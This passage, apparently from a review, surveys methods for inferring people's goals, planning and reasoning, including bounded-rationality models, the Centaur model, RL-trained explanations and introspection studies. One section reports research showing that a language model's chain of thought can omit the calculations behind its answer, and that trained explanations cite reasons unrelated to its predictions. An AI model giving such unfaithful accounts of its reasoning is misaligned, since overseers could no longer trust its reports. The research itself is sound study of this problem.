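A small mismatch doesn't necessarily make the method fail. DM1's point for gaining more years doesn't fit the scoring formula either, because a lead of one year earns as much as a lead of ten, but the method still found DM1's other two thresholds. Simulations with rules outside the family can therefore show which mismatches matter, but only for rules that somebody has thought of.

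### Inferring goals from plans that go wrong

A choice between two patients takes one step, but many decisions require a series of steps. A person can fail to reach her goal because she gives in to temptation or doesn't plan far enough ahead. Several methods try to infer a person's goal and these limitations together.

Evans and colleagues modelled temptation by dividing the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 6 to Alice and a meal at the vegetarian cafe is worth 10. When she sets out, the donut store is three steps away and the cafe five, so she values them at 6/4 = 1.5 and 10/6 = 1.7 and heads for the cafe. Her route passes the door of the donut store, where she values the donut at the full 6 and the cafe, still two steps away, at only 10/3 = 3.3. She buys the donut, although she would have chosen the cafe if both had been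 equally close.

Evans and colleagues then considered a walker who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by a long route that avoided a donut store. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, whereas a model without temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the cafe, which is close to the model's answer but also to an even split.

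Limited planning can be just as misleading. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues describe someone looking for a gem in a maze. The red gem is behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. She could collect two more keys first, but she uses her only key on the first door and gets stuck at the second. The table gives invented probabilities that she would open the first door, depending on which gem she wants and how far ahead she plans.

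| Gem she wants | If she plans far ahead | If she is short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2% | 90% |
| Yellow | 5% | 5% |
| Blue | 5% | 5% |

Suppose an observer initially thinks she is equally likely to want each gem. If the observer assumes that she plans far ahead, seeing her open the door lowers the probability that she wants the red gem from 33% to 2/(2 + 5 + 5) = 17%. If the observer instead thinks she is equally likely to be short-sighted or to plan far ahead, the observer averages the two columns, and the probability rises to 46/(46 + 5 + 5) = 82%. This observer also becomes 89% sure that she is short-sighted. In the next maze, an assistant could then point out the other keys before she wasted the first one.

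*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that infers a person's goal while she is still moving. It assumes that she considers a limited number of possible positions, acts on the most promising partial plan and then plans again. The algorithm keeps a set of guesses about her goal and current plan, and extends each guessed plan only when she has moved beyond it. On ten mazes, its inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average judgement of eight people, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumed perfect planning with random slips.

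Agreement with human observers shows that the algorithm interprets behaviour much as people do, but people can misread one another. Alanqary and colleagues' larger tests, with 18 and 27 observers, had the same limitation. The researchers designed the movements themselves, so they could compare the model's inferences with the observers' but not with anyone's planning.

Tan and colleagues also ran a small test on five people with known goals. Three-quarters of the way through each task, the algorithm ranked the correct goal first in 79% of the mazes, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time when people stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Both results are well above chance, but they depend on a reasonable guess about how people judge their progress. When simulated planners used a cruder measure of progress than the algorithm assumed, its accuracy on the word task fell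 from 87% to 43%.

### How far ahead people plan

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) inferred how much planning each person or group does. Their method works with procedures that have a usable answer at every stage. For example, a search that looks 20 moves ahead also finds the best choice for someone who looks only one, two or ten moves ahead, so a single run is enough to compare all those possibilities.

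Jacob and colleagues first tested this on simulated walkers that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly and correctly predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann-rational model. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to mistakes about how much the walkers valued each exit, which was harder to infer than how far they looked ahead.

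The gains were much smaller with real people. In about 75,000 moves from online chess games, the method predicted 44.2% of moves when it estimated the amount of search separately for each skill level. The best alternative predicted 43.8%, and a network that only imitated human moves predicted 42.1%. In a game where one player describes a colour for another to pick out, the new method was slightly better than the alternative when the researchers grouped players by skill, and slightly worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty.

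The estimated amounts of search are more informative than the accuracy. They rose with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game, as one would expect if they measured something real. But they don't show that people search the way the algorithm does. A strong player might recognise a good position at a glance, which the method could count as a longer search. The chess study also assumed that everyone was trying to win, so it did not have to infer goals and planning together.

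### Letting small networks find the procedure

All these methods can find only procedures that a researcher has thought to include. Researchers can instead let a computer search more widely, then examine what it finds. Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks with as few as one to four units to the choices of individual animals and people. Each unit holds one number that changes after every choice and its outcome. With so few numbers, researchers can plot how each outcome changes the network's preferences and identify a rule.

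In one task, two monkeys chose repeatedly between two options, one of which gave a reward more often until the odds switched without warning. In standard models of learning, an option loses value when it gives no reward. The networks suggested instead that its value drifts towards the value of the other option. If the monkey values the unrewarded option at 0.8 and the other at 0.5, both rules lower the unrewarded option's value. But if it values the unrewarded option at 0.2, the standard rule lowers that value further, while the new rule raises it towards 0.5. Li and colleagues added this drift to a standard model, which then predicted the monkeys' choices nearly as well as the two-unit network did.

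The researchers also simulated agents with known learning rules. The best networks predicted these agents as well as the true rules did, using the same number of changing quantities. This makes it less likely that the structure found in the networks was spurious. But a network's units may still not correspond to anything in the brain, because a network can reproduce a rule's predictions while storing the information differently.

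The networks need a lot of data. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in a typical cognitive model, and the networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices per animal to do better than those models. People in such experiments usually make far fewer choices. Li and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network for each individual to copy the large network's predictions. For one mouse, this reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350.

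The researchers applied this method to three tasks with 1,010, 918 and 1,961 people, who each made 150 to 200 choices. Networks with two to four units predicted people's choices better than any standard model with the same number of changing quantities, though the best predictions came from networks with 5 to 20 units. The results may be less specific to each person than they appear, because the large network can fill gaps in one person's record with patterns from other people.

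### Programs that language models write

Language models can also search for procedures by writing them as short programs. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025) treats these programs as hypotheses about how people and animals learn and decide. Researchers can read such a program line by line, which is harder to do with a neural network.

Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) point out in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* that a program might fit the data well by using an outcome that the person had not yet seen. Their system, DisCo, scrambles the later part of a record and rejects any program whose predictions for the earlier part change. DisCo also looks for parameters that rise and fall together across people. The data cannot separate the effects of such parameters, so DisCo asks the language model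 to simplify the program.

DisCo wrote and tested 200 programs in each run. The table compares its programs with standard models on data from people left out of the search. The score combines prediction errors with a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better. DisCo's scores are averages over five runs that began from whichever starting program worked best.

| Task | Participants in the dataset | Best standard model | DisCo |
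|---|---|---|---|
| Planning over two steps | 548 | 255.2 | 221.2 |
| Learning which of three options pays | 386 | 76.1 | 70.6 |
| Recognising words seen earlier | 1,358 | 61.8 | 52.0 |

The standard models were fairly simple, so these gains don't show that DisCo beats the best work by human experts. A test without the check on programs was more informative. The system then produced programs that broke the rules of the task, and their parameters were less consistently linked to separate psychological measures of the same people.

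Even when a program passes every check, a different program may fit people's choices equally well. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that automated search can find different programs that behave identically, and suggests requiring programs to predict brain activity as well as choices. Other researchers use what people say about their decisions as additional evidence.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, use people's mistakes on visual puzzles to show how common such rivals are. Each puzzle illustrates a hidden rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the person has to apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers gave a language model a program for the correct rule and one person's wrong answer, and the model proposed small edits to the program that might lead to that answer. They ran each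 edited program and kept it only if it reproduced the answer exactly.

The dataset contained 6,261 different wrong answers from 1,387 people. The programs reproduced 49.1% of the wrong attempts, typically after two or three edits, so many mistakes seem to come from rules close to the correct one. On puzzles with a correct program written by a person, the programs for wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the correct program. Because the method tends to shorten programs, LeGris and colleagues repeated it with correct answers, and those programs were only 5.2% shorter. The difference supports the idea that people often settle for a simpler rule.

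It is less certain that any particular program is the rule someone used. The method keeps programs that reproduce an answer the language model has already seen, so a match is not a prediction. The method found a median of two programs for each wrong answer it could reproduce. For example, one answer fits both a program that always picks a fixed colour and one that also selects objects differently.

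The example grids offer a partial check, since people saw them before answering. Only 22.6% of the reproduced attempts corresponded to programs that got at least one example right. For the others, the person may have adopted a rule that failed on every example, or made a mistake while applying a better rule that the search did not find. Asking her to solve a second grid with the same rule could help distinguish these possibilities, if the candidate programs give different answers on it.

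## Experiments with language models trained on human choices

A program that reproduces someone's wrong answer contains a rule that researchers can check. Other researchers have trained large language models directly on people's choices, without asking for a rule. These models can handle almost any task that can be described in writing, and they often predict people's choices better than specialised psychological theories do, but it is harder to tell what their success reveals about how people think.

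### How Centaur learned from ten million choices

The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it by training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on a dataset called Psych-101. They made the dataset by rewriting as text the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. The experiments include studies of gambling, memory, learning and planning.

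A language model normally learns by predicting every next piece of a text. Binz and colleagues marked the participants' responses and counted only the errors on those:

Loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(response | everything earlier in the record)

Here N is the number of responses. Centaur therefore gained nothing from learning to reproduce the instructions. It is a human simulator by design, since the loss rewards it for reproducing people's mistakes as well as their good choices. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

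The same formula measures how well a finished model predicts people, and a lower score is better. The score is 0 if the model is always certain of the response the person gave, and 0.69 if it always gives two options equal chances.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
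| Familiar kind of task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | not compared |

For the first row, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur predicted people's choices better than those models in all but one experiment.

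The second row uses the *two-step task*, which became important in the dispute over Centaur. A participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. She then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may give her treasure. Suppose the first ship takes her to the planet it rarely visits, and she finds treasure there. She will pick the first ship again if she just repeats the choice that led to treasure, but if she thinks about the routes, she will switch to the second ship, which usually flies to that planet. Her choices are therefore evidence of how she plans. Centaur had been trained on the spaceship version, and it still predicted people's choices well when the story was about magic carpets.

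In the third row, people choose repeatedly between three options with unknown payoffs. Psych-101 contains versions of this task with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The specialised model did badly, given that random guessing would score 1.10. Centaur transferred to the three-option version much better than the specialised model did, but a model fitted to that version might have done as well as Centaur. In the logic test, Centaur typically gave people's answers a probability of only 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

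Prediction is easier when a model is given everything a person has done so far. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur play alone, with its own earlier choices as the record. In the *horizon task*, which measures how people explore two uncertain options, it scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8. In the two-step task, as with people, some of its simulated players repeated choices that had been rewarded, some used their knowledge of which first choice led to which second-stage options, and some mixed the two strategies.

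### A model of cognition or only of behaviour?

Binz's institute, Helmholtz Munich, titled its announcement *AI That Thinks Like Us and Could Help Explain How We Think*. In the paper, Binz and colleagues more cautiously describe a model that can predict behaviour in any domain as an important step towards a unified theory of the mind.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads away from such a theory because it proposes no mechanism. A theory of the mind has to rule some things out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues expect that Centaur could learn this reversed pattern as easily as the real one if the data contained it. In that case, its success with human data would not explain why people behave as they do. The paper's title refers to the related problem that even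 a failure by Centaur would not have refuted any claim about the mind. If it had predicted people badly, nobody could have said whether to blame the data, the training method or some of the 70 billion parameters.

Binz and colleagues have evidence that Centaur learned something specific to people. In one study, participants in economic games had to predict the responses of either a person or an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur predicted the human responses with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%. The original participants' results showed a similar difference. But this only partly answers the objection, which is about what the same method would learn from different data.

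Orr and colleagues also question whether Centaur and the participants did the same tasks. In one experiment, people had to quickly press a button when they saw one colour and hold back when they saw another. Centaur instead read lines stating, for example, that someone saw a colour and pressed X after 381 milliseconds. To match Centaur's training, a person would have to read about 135,000 such lines before predicting the rest. People might well use different mental processes for the two versions, and Binz and colleagues did not test people on the written one.

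The critics also make a weaker objection, that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every recorded choice. Training adjusted only about 100 million parameters, and a model that had merely memorised its data would have done poorly in the tests on new people.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, examined the two-step task more closely. From standard theories they derived four features of how people do it:

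- People update their estimates after each outcome.
- They can combine their knowledge of the routes with the value of each planet.
- They keep recent events in mind.
- They can hold only three or four items in mind at once.

Da Pelo and colleagues concluded that Centaur has only the third feature. On scales from 0 to 1, they gave it 0.96 for matching human performance and 0.17 for having a human-like structure.

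The point about memory is convincing, because Centaur has access to the full record of a session. The conclusions about updating and planning are less certain, because they are based on how Centaur is built rather than on measurements of what it computes. Its parameters stay fixed during the task, but its internal activity changes with every new line of the record. Through that activity, it could update estimates or combine them with the routes, even though nobody designed it to.

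Da Pelo and colleagues then tested five general language models that had not trained on Psych-101. The best of them scored 0.54 at predicting human choices in the two-step task, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But the general models could look up a file listing the outcomes of each trial, including which aliens would give treasure. When the researchers removed the current trial's outcomes, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. The models had come close to Centaur mainly by using information that no human player has when choosing, so the experiment does not show that ordinary language models predict people as well as Centaur does.

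Some details in the same paper weaken the case for Centaur. The specialised model of the two-step task in Centaur's published code uses the same five settings for everybody, while Centaur is given each person's earlier choices and can adjust to their habits. Part of Centaur's advantage may come from this flexibility rather than from a better account of planning. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to make it. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty is calculated from the predicted choices, so it adds no independent evidence about what happens while someone decides.

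Binz agrees that Centaur needs outside tests. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that the team made the model freely available for this purpose. The team also planned to quadruple the training data and include a wider range of people, since most of the original participants were educated Westerners.

### Placing people and models on the same scales

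*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test in which people and language models played the same game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which one is the 90% button. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time and perfect play 67.8%. The human players succeeded about 61% of the time, as did the best language models.

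The researchers described every player's strategy with the same few numbers. One of them, β, measures how quickly clues lose weight as they age. When β is positive, a clue from n rounds ago has the weight e^(−βn). If β is 0, all clues count equally, and if β is 0.5, a clue from five rounds ago has 8% of the weight of a new one. A negative β means that the earliest clues count most.

Another number, κ, measures how decisively the player turns beliefs into a final answer. If the player weighs all the evidence equally and has no favourite button, the chance of naming a button is proportional to the probability the evidence gives it, raised to the power κ. Suppose the evidence gives the four buttons probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%.

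| κ | Chance of naming the most likely button |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 96% |

When language models reasoned at length before answering, their β generally moved closer to zero and their κ rose, which brought them nearer to the human players. But the models still differed from people in how they lost points, which a comparison of success rates alone would not have shown. Compared with perfect play, people lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing less informative buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they had seen. The models with extended reasoning lost 5.1 points through their choice of buttons and 2.9 through wrong conclusions.

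These numbers summarise strategies but do not identify the steps behind them. A player may have a high β because she forgets old clues or because she suspects that the unusual button has changed. For every player, the fitted strategies predicted unseen choices better than simple frequencies did, and the method recovered known settings from simulated players. However, the researchers pooled the human participants into a single player, whose average strategy may not match any individual's.

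Centaur performed near chance in this game, no better than comparable Llama models, and its fitted strategy was forgetful, indecisive and far from the human one. This is only one task, and playing a game alone is harder than predicting the next choice of someone whose earlier choices are visible. But Centaur did play like people in the horizon and two-step tasks, which were both in its training data. If it had learned a general human way of weighing evidence, some of that should have carried over to this game.

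### Training a model to give reasons

Centaur predicts choices without explaining them. Zhu and colleagues tried to obtain explanations as well as predictions in the experiment where three training methods predicted choices between gambles about equally well. In one problem, option A pays $27 for certain, while option B pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10% probability. About 71% of people chose B, and the model had to predict that percentage.

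All three versions started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues trained them on 13,102 problems and held out another 1,462 for testing.

| Training method | What the training scores | Squared error on new problems | Gives reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Every part of the written answer | 0.0144 | No |
| Centaur's method | Only the percentages | 0.0155 | No |
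| Reinforcement learning | How close the prediction is | 0.0148 | Yes |

An error of 0.0144 corresponds to missing the true percentage by about 12 points. Before training, the model's error was 0.0694, or about 26 points.

In the reinforcement learning version, the model writes 12 attempts at each problem, each consisting of some reasoning followed by a prediction. The reward for an attempt is

R = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|.

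With an actual share of 71%, a prediction of 60% earns 0.89 and a prediction of 80% earns 0.91. An attempt earns nothing if its two percentages do not form a valid split. The model can earn up to 0.5 more for giving exactly one prediction, after the reasoning. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The reward does not measure whether the reasoning is true of the people who made the choices, so the reasoning improves only if better reasoning leads to better predictions.

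The resulting explanations relied mainly on *expected value*, the average payoff if someone took a gamble many times ($31.70 for option B), and risk aversion, a dislike of uncertain payoffs. Twenty volunteers, mostly students and researchers, compared these explanations with those of the untrained model and judged the new ones more reasonable 61.5% of the time.

The method needs a capable model to start with. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model of 2 billion parameters, reinforcement learning gave an error of 0.0526, compared with about 0.016 for the other two methods. The small model's explanations rarely included expected value calculations.

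To test whether the explanations affected the predictions, the researchers removed the final prediction from each response and swapped the remaining text between the trained and untrained models. The untrained model's error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212 when it was given the trained model's reasoning, while the trained model's error rose from 0.0148 to 0.0695 when it was given the untrained model's reasoning.

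The text clearly matters, but it is less clear which part of it matters, because an explanation can state its conclusion before the formal prediction. If the remaining text said that most people would choose B, the other model could use that statement and ignore the reasons for it.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the untrained model explanations generated by the versions trained with the other two methods. Its error did not improve, at 0.0785 with one set of explanations and 0.0728 with the other. A model can therefore learn to predict people's choices well without learning to produce useful explanations of them.

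### Are they the participants' reasons?

Researchers can check a model's explanations by using choosers whose reasons are known. Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with choices by simulated choosers who always picked the option with the higher expected value. The model's explanations correctly came to focus on calculating and comparing expected values, but some still mentioned risk aversion, which these choosers did not have. The researchers suggest this was partly because they still instructed the model to think like an expert on human behaviour.

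Another set of simulated choosers ignored the money and tended to prefer the gamble with fewer possible outcomes. The model learned to predict their choices with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1. Its explanations mentioned complexity more often as training went on, but complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the reasons given. So a model can predict choices almost perfectly while its explanations often cite considerations that played no part in them. The result also supports Orr and colleagues' suspicion that a language model can learn non-human patterns of choice as well as human ones.

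Nobody recorded why the real participants chose as they did, and the model predicted only the percentage choosing each option. Of the 71% who chose B, some may have compared average payoffs, while others may have hoped for the $92 or thought that $25 was close enough to $27. A single explanation of the percentage cannot describe how each of them reasoned.

Researchers could test a claim about the participants' reasons by changing a problem so that different reasons lead to different choices. Suppose option A paid $27 with a probability of 99% instead of for certain. Its expected value would fall by only 27 cents, so people who compare expected values should hardly react. People who chose A because it was certain should be much more likely to switch to B. If the model's explanation of a person's earlier choices predicted her new choice better than a rival explanation did, that would be evidence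 that it was correct. Researchers could also compare the explanation with what she said while deciding.

Even then, the method would be most likely to find reasons that psychologists have already described. Zhu and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning mostly brings out ideas the model learned in its original training. They doubt it would have discovered prospect theory, an influential account of how people treat gains and losses, before psychologists did.

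### Machine reasoning beside students' own

Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared a model's reasoning with what people said aloud. They used 630 remarks by 10 students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They told GPT-4.1, OpenAI's general language model, to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. In one condition, the model was given only the student's previous remark. In the other, it was also given the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

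The model's remarks had little in common with the students'. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, they averaged 0.16 with little context and 0.19 with more. They also followed from the preceding context much more closely than the students' remarks did, especially when the model had more context. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model began a step-by-step solution to the whole problem.

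GPT-4.1 also greatly overestimated how well the students would do. They got about 36% of the steps right, but the model's average estimate of their chance of success was 69% with little context and 83% with more. The model was barely better than chance at predicting which steps they would get right. It still overestimated their success when it gave yes-or-no predictions, but by less.

The study covered only 10 students and one subject, so it cannot show how large these differences are in general. Borchers and colleagues also used deliberately simple instructions and did not train the model on students' speech, though such training might have made its remarks more realistic. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about explanations that merely sound sensible. Zhu and colleagues' volunteers picked the more reasonable of two explanations, but real reasoning is often fragmentary, uncertain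 or wrong, so a judge may prefer a tidied-up explanation that misrepresents how the person reasoned.

### What a chain of thought can leave out

To establish that an AI reasons as a person does, researchers need to know how the AI reasons too. They can read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer, but this text may match a person's reasoning when the model's actual reasoning does not. For example, a hospital's AI might write that it gave a patient one point for having dependants, as a physician would, when its network actually counted every dependant.

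In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 language models on arithmetic and required them to answer without writing any working. Many could still do a good deal of arithmetic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, correctly multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers 96% of the time, with no intermediate steps in its output.

The researchers then placed the numbers from 1 to 100 between each question and its answer. This filler was the same every time, so it contained no information about the problem. Yet it raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic problems and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Claude Opus 4.6 improved more on the multi-step problems, from 61.7% to 91.7%, but the researchers could not insert the filler directly for that model, which may have distorted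 the result. The remaining models gained less or nothing, and a few did slightly worse.

Extra room to calculate before answering cannot fully explain why the filler helps a model. In one test with another model, the filler still helped when the researchers prevented the part of the network processing it from receiving any information about the question. The gains were small compared with those from written reasoning, and the problems were artificial. The experiment shows that a model's text can omit calculations that affect its answer, but it does not show how much the text omits when the model advises a physician or predicts a person's choice between gambles.

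A model's chain of thought can also lag behind its decision. Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Boppana and colleagues, who could read a model's final answer from its internal activity long before a reader could detect it in the chain of thought. The chain of thought may still influence the answer, as the swapped explanations did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, so researchers have to test how much it reveals in each setting.

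Researchers can partly check a strategy inferred from a model's choices by examining the model's internal activity. Guiomar and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose parameters are public. In one of their button games, the evidence favoured button C at first, then button A from around round 11. The strategy they had fitted to the model's choices implied that it would switch from C to A if it reasoned at length, but not if it reasoned briefly. The model's internal activity matched this prediction. With long reasoning, the activity had settled by round 14 into the pattern that usually accompanied a choice of A, and with brief reasoning it stayed close to the pattern for C. This is a correlation in a single example game. To show that the model uses these patterns to decide, researchers would have to alter them and see whether its choices changed.

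## Experiments with what people say about their reasoning

Researchers can look inside a language model for the steps behind its answer, but with a person the nearest equivalent is to ask. Someone who has just chosen between two kidney patients can usually give a reason, and that reason might help researchers decide between explanations that fit her choices equally well. But people can also give reasons when they have no idea what influenced them, so researchers need to know when a stated reason is evidence of how the person chose.

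### The case against asking

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to how they reach their judgements. In their best-known study, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when interviewers asked directly.

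In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

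People also reported influences that did not exist. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a baby drowns, and some of them read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it thought it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that both kinds of error occur because people who are asked for a reason think of a plausible cause and report it, instead of remembering what happened in their heads. In several of the studies, people who had only read a description of the experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. If this account is right, an explanation is accurate only when the true cause is plausible, and an AI could infer the cause as well from a general theory of why people do things as from the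 person's explanation.

Later experiments on *choice blindness* asked people to explain choices they had not made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting suspicions they reported later. Some justified the choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In 2010, the same group swapped the jams and teas that 180 supermarket shoppers had just picked, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

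These experiments show that people can invent a fluent, specific explanation on the spot, but not that they invent their explanations of real choices. In the word experiment, half the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, so many of those who denied any influence may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

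*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might be right that the last pair seemed the sheerest to her, and not know that its position made it seem so. The impression would be a step in her reasoning, and the position would be a cause of that step. An AI needs to identify the step to model her reasoning, and it also needs to identify the cause to correct her mistakes.

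### Speaking during a task and explaining it afterwards

Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on how and when researchers ask for it. They proposed that people can report what they are paying attention to, which stays briefly in a short-term memory that holds perhaps four items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head has to keep intermediate results such as 315 in mind, so she can say them aloud. Someone adding 3 and 4 has no steps to report, because she just remembers the answer. As people practice a procedure, they get faster and stop paying attention to its intermediate steps, so they have less to report.

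This theory distinguishes between asking someone to think aloud and asking her to explain her reasoning. Thinking aloud means saying what is already on her mind, which may slow her down a little but should not change how she solves the problem. To explain herself, she must look for reasons and connections she might otherwise have ignored, and this can change what she does next. If she explains later, she will also have lost much of what passed through her short-term memory and may fill the gaps by guessing.

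The wording of a question matters too. If a researcher asks "Did you try to get to 12 first?", a person can say yes without remembering anything. If she mentions the 12 herself while working, that is much stronger evidence. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson's participants were often wrong because the questions were about things they had never attended to. The shoppers had no memory of position affecting them, so they could only guess.

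Ericsson and Simon found just one study that claimed a conflict between people's behaviour and what they said during a task. William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp had people state a rule each time they sorted an illustrated card into one of two piles. When the researchers rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct rule only 48.4% of the time, so they seemed to be following a rule they could not state.

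Donelson Dulany and Daniel O'Connell showed in 1963 that guessing could explain the gap. If people knew the answer for 43.6% of the cards and guessed the rest, they would be right on

43.6% + ½ × 56.4% = 71.8%

of them. So they knew the right pile about as often as they stated the right rule. In 34,408 trials, people put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would only 11 times. A conflict between words and behaviour can therefore come from the way researchers measure either one.

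What people leave out is weaker evidence about their reasoning than what they say, because they tend to stop talking when a task becomes difficult. That is often when an observer would most like to hear from them.

### Checking reports against a hundred choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know how much weight they give to features they can see, whereas the stocking study tested whether people noticed one hidden influence. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants rated how much each feature had mattered and reported whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important feature.

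The researchers then estimated each person's weights and shortcuts from the choices and compared them with the reports. They recruited 300 people for each of the three studies and analysed data from 235 to 251 of them in each.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
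| The same, without people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About one person in six would have reported the whole method correctly by guessing. People therefore knew a good deal about their weights but less about how they combined them. Specialists had expected people to know less about their weights. When Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, the scientists' average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, and only three of them predicted 0.80 or higher. Their average prediction for the method was 36%, which was almost exactly right.

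The study also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers, but this time the observers were less accurate than the participants. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of participants who were not paid for accuracy. Participants were also more likely than observers to identify the method they had used. They evidently had information about their decisions that observers could not get from the choices alone.

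Morris and colleagues note that participants might have had that information without observing their own thoughts. A participant might remember earlier decisions about where to live, or just know that she hates small homes. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. For an AI that needs to know someone's weights, the accuracy of the person's report matters more than how the person knows them.

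The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that such a warning might make reports more accurate. Morris and colleagues also listed the features in a table, whereas no shopper had a reason to think about the position of the stockings. People may know how much they care about a home's size without knowing that they favour whichever home is on the right. An AI could ask people how much size matters to them, and test for the effect of position by changing the order of the homes.

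Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, found a less favourable result. Its 471 participants each named the feature that mattered most to them, and only 12.9% named the one that their choices implied. Picking one of the nine features at random would produce a match about 11% of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, which is very few for estimating nine weights, so some mismatches may come from errors in the estimates rather than from people misjudging what matters to them.

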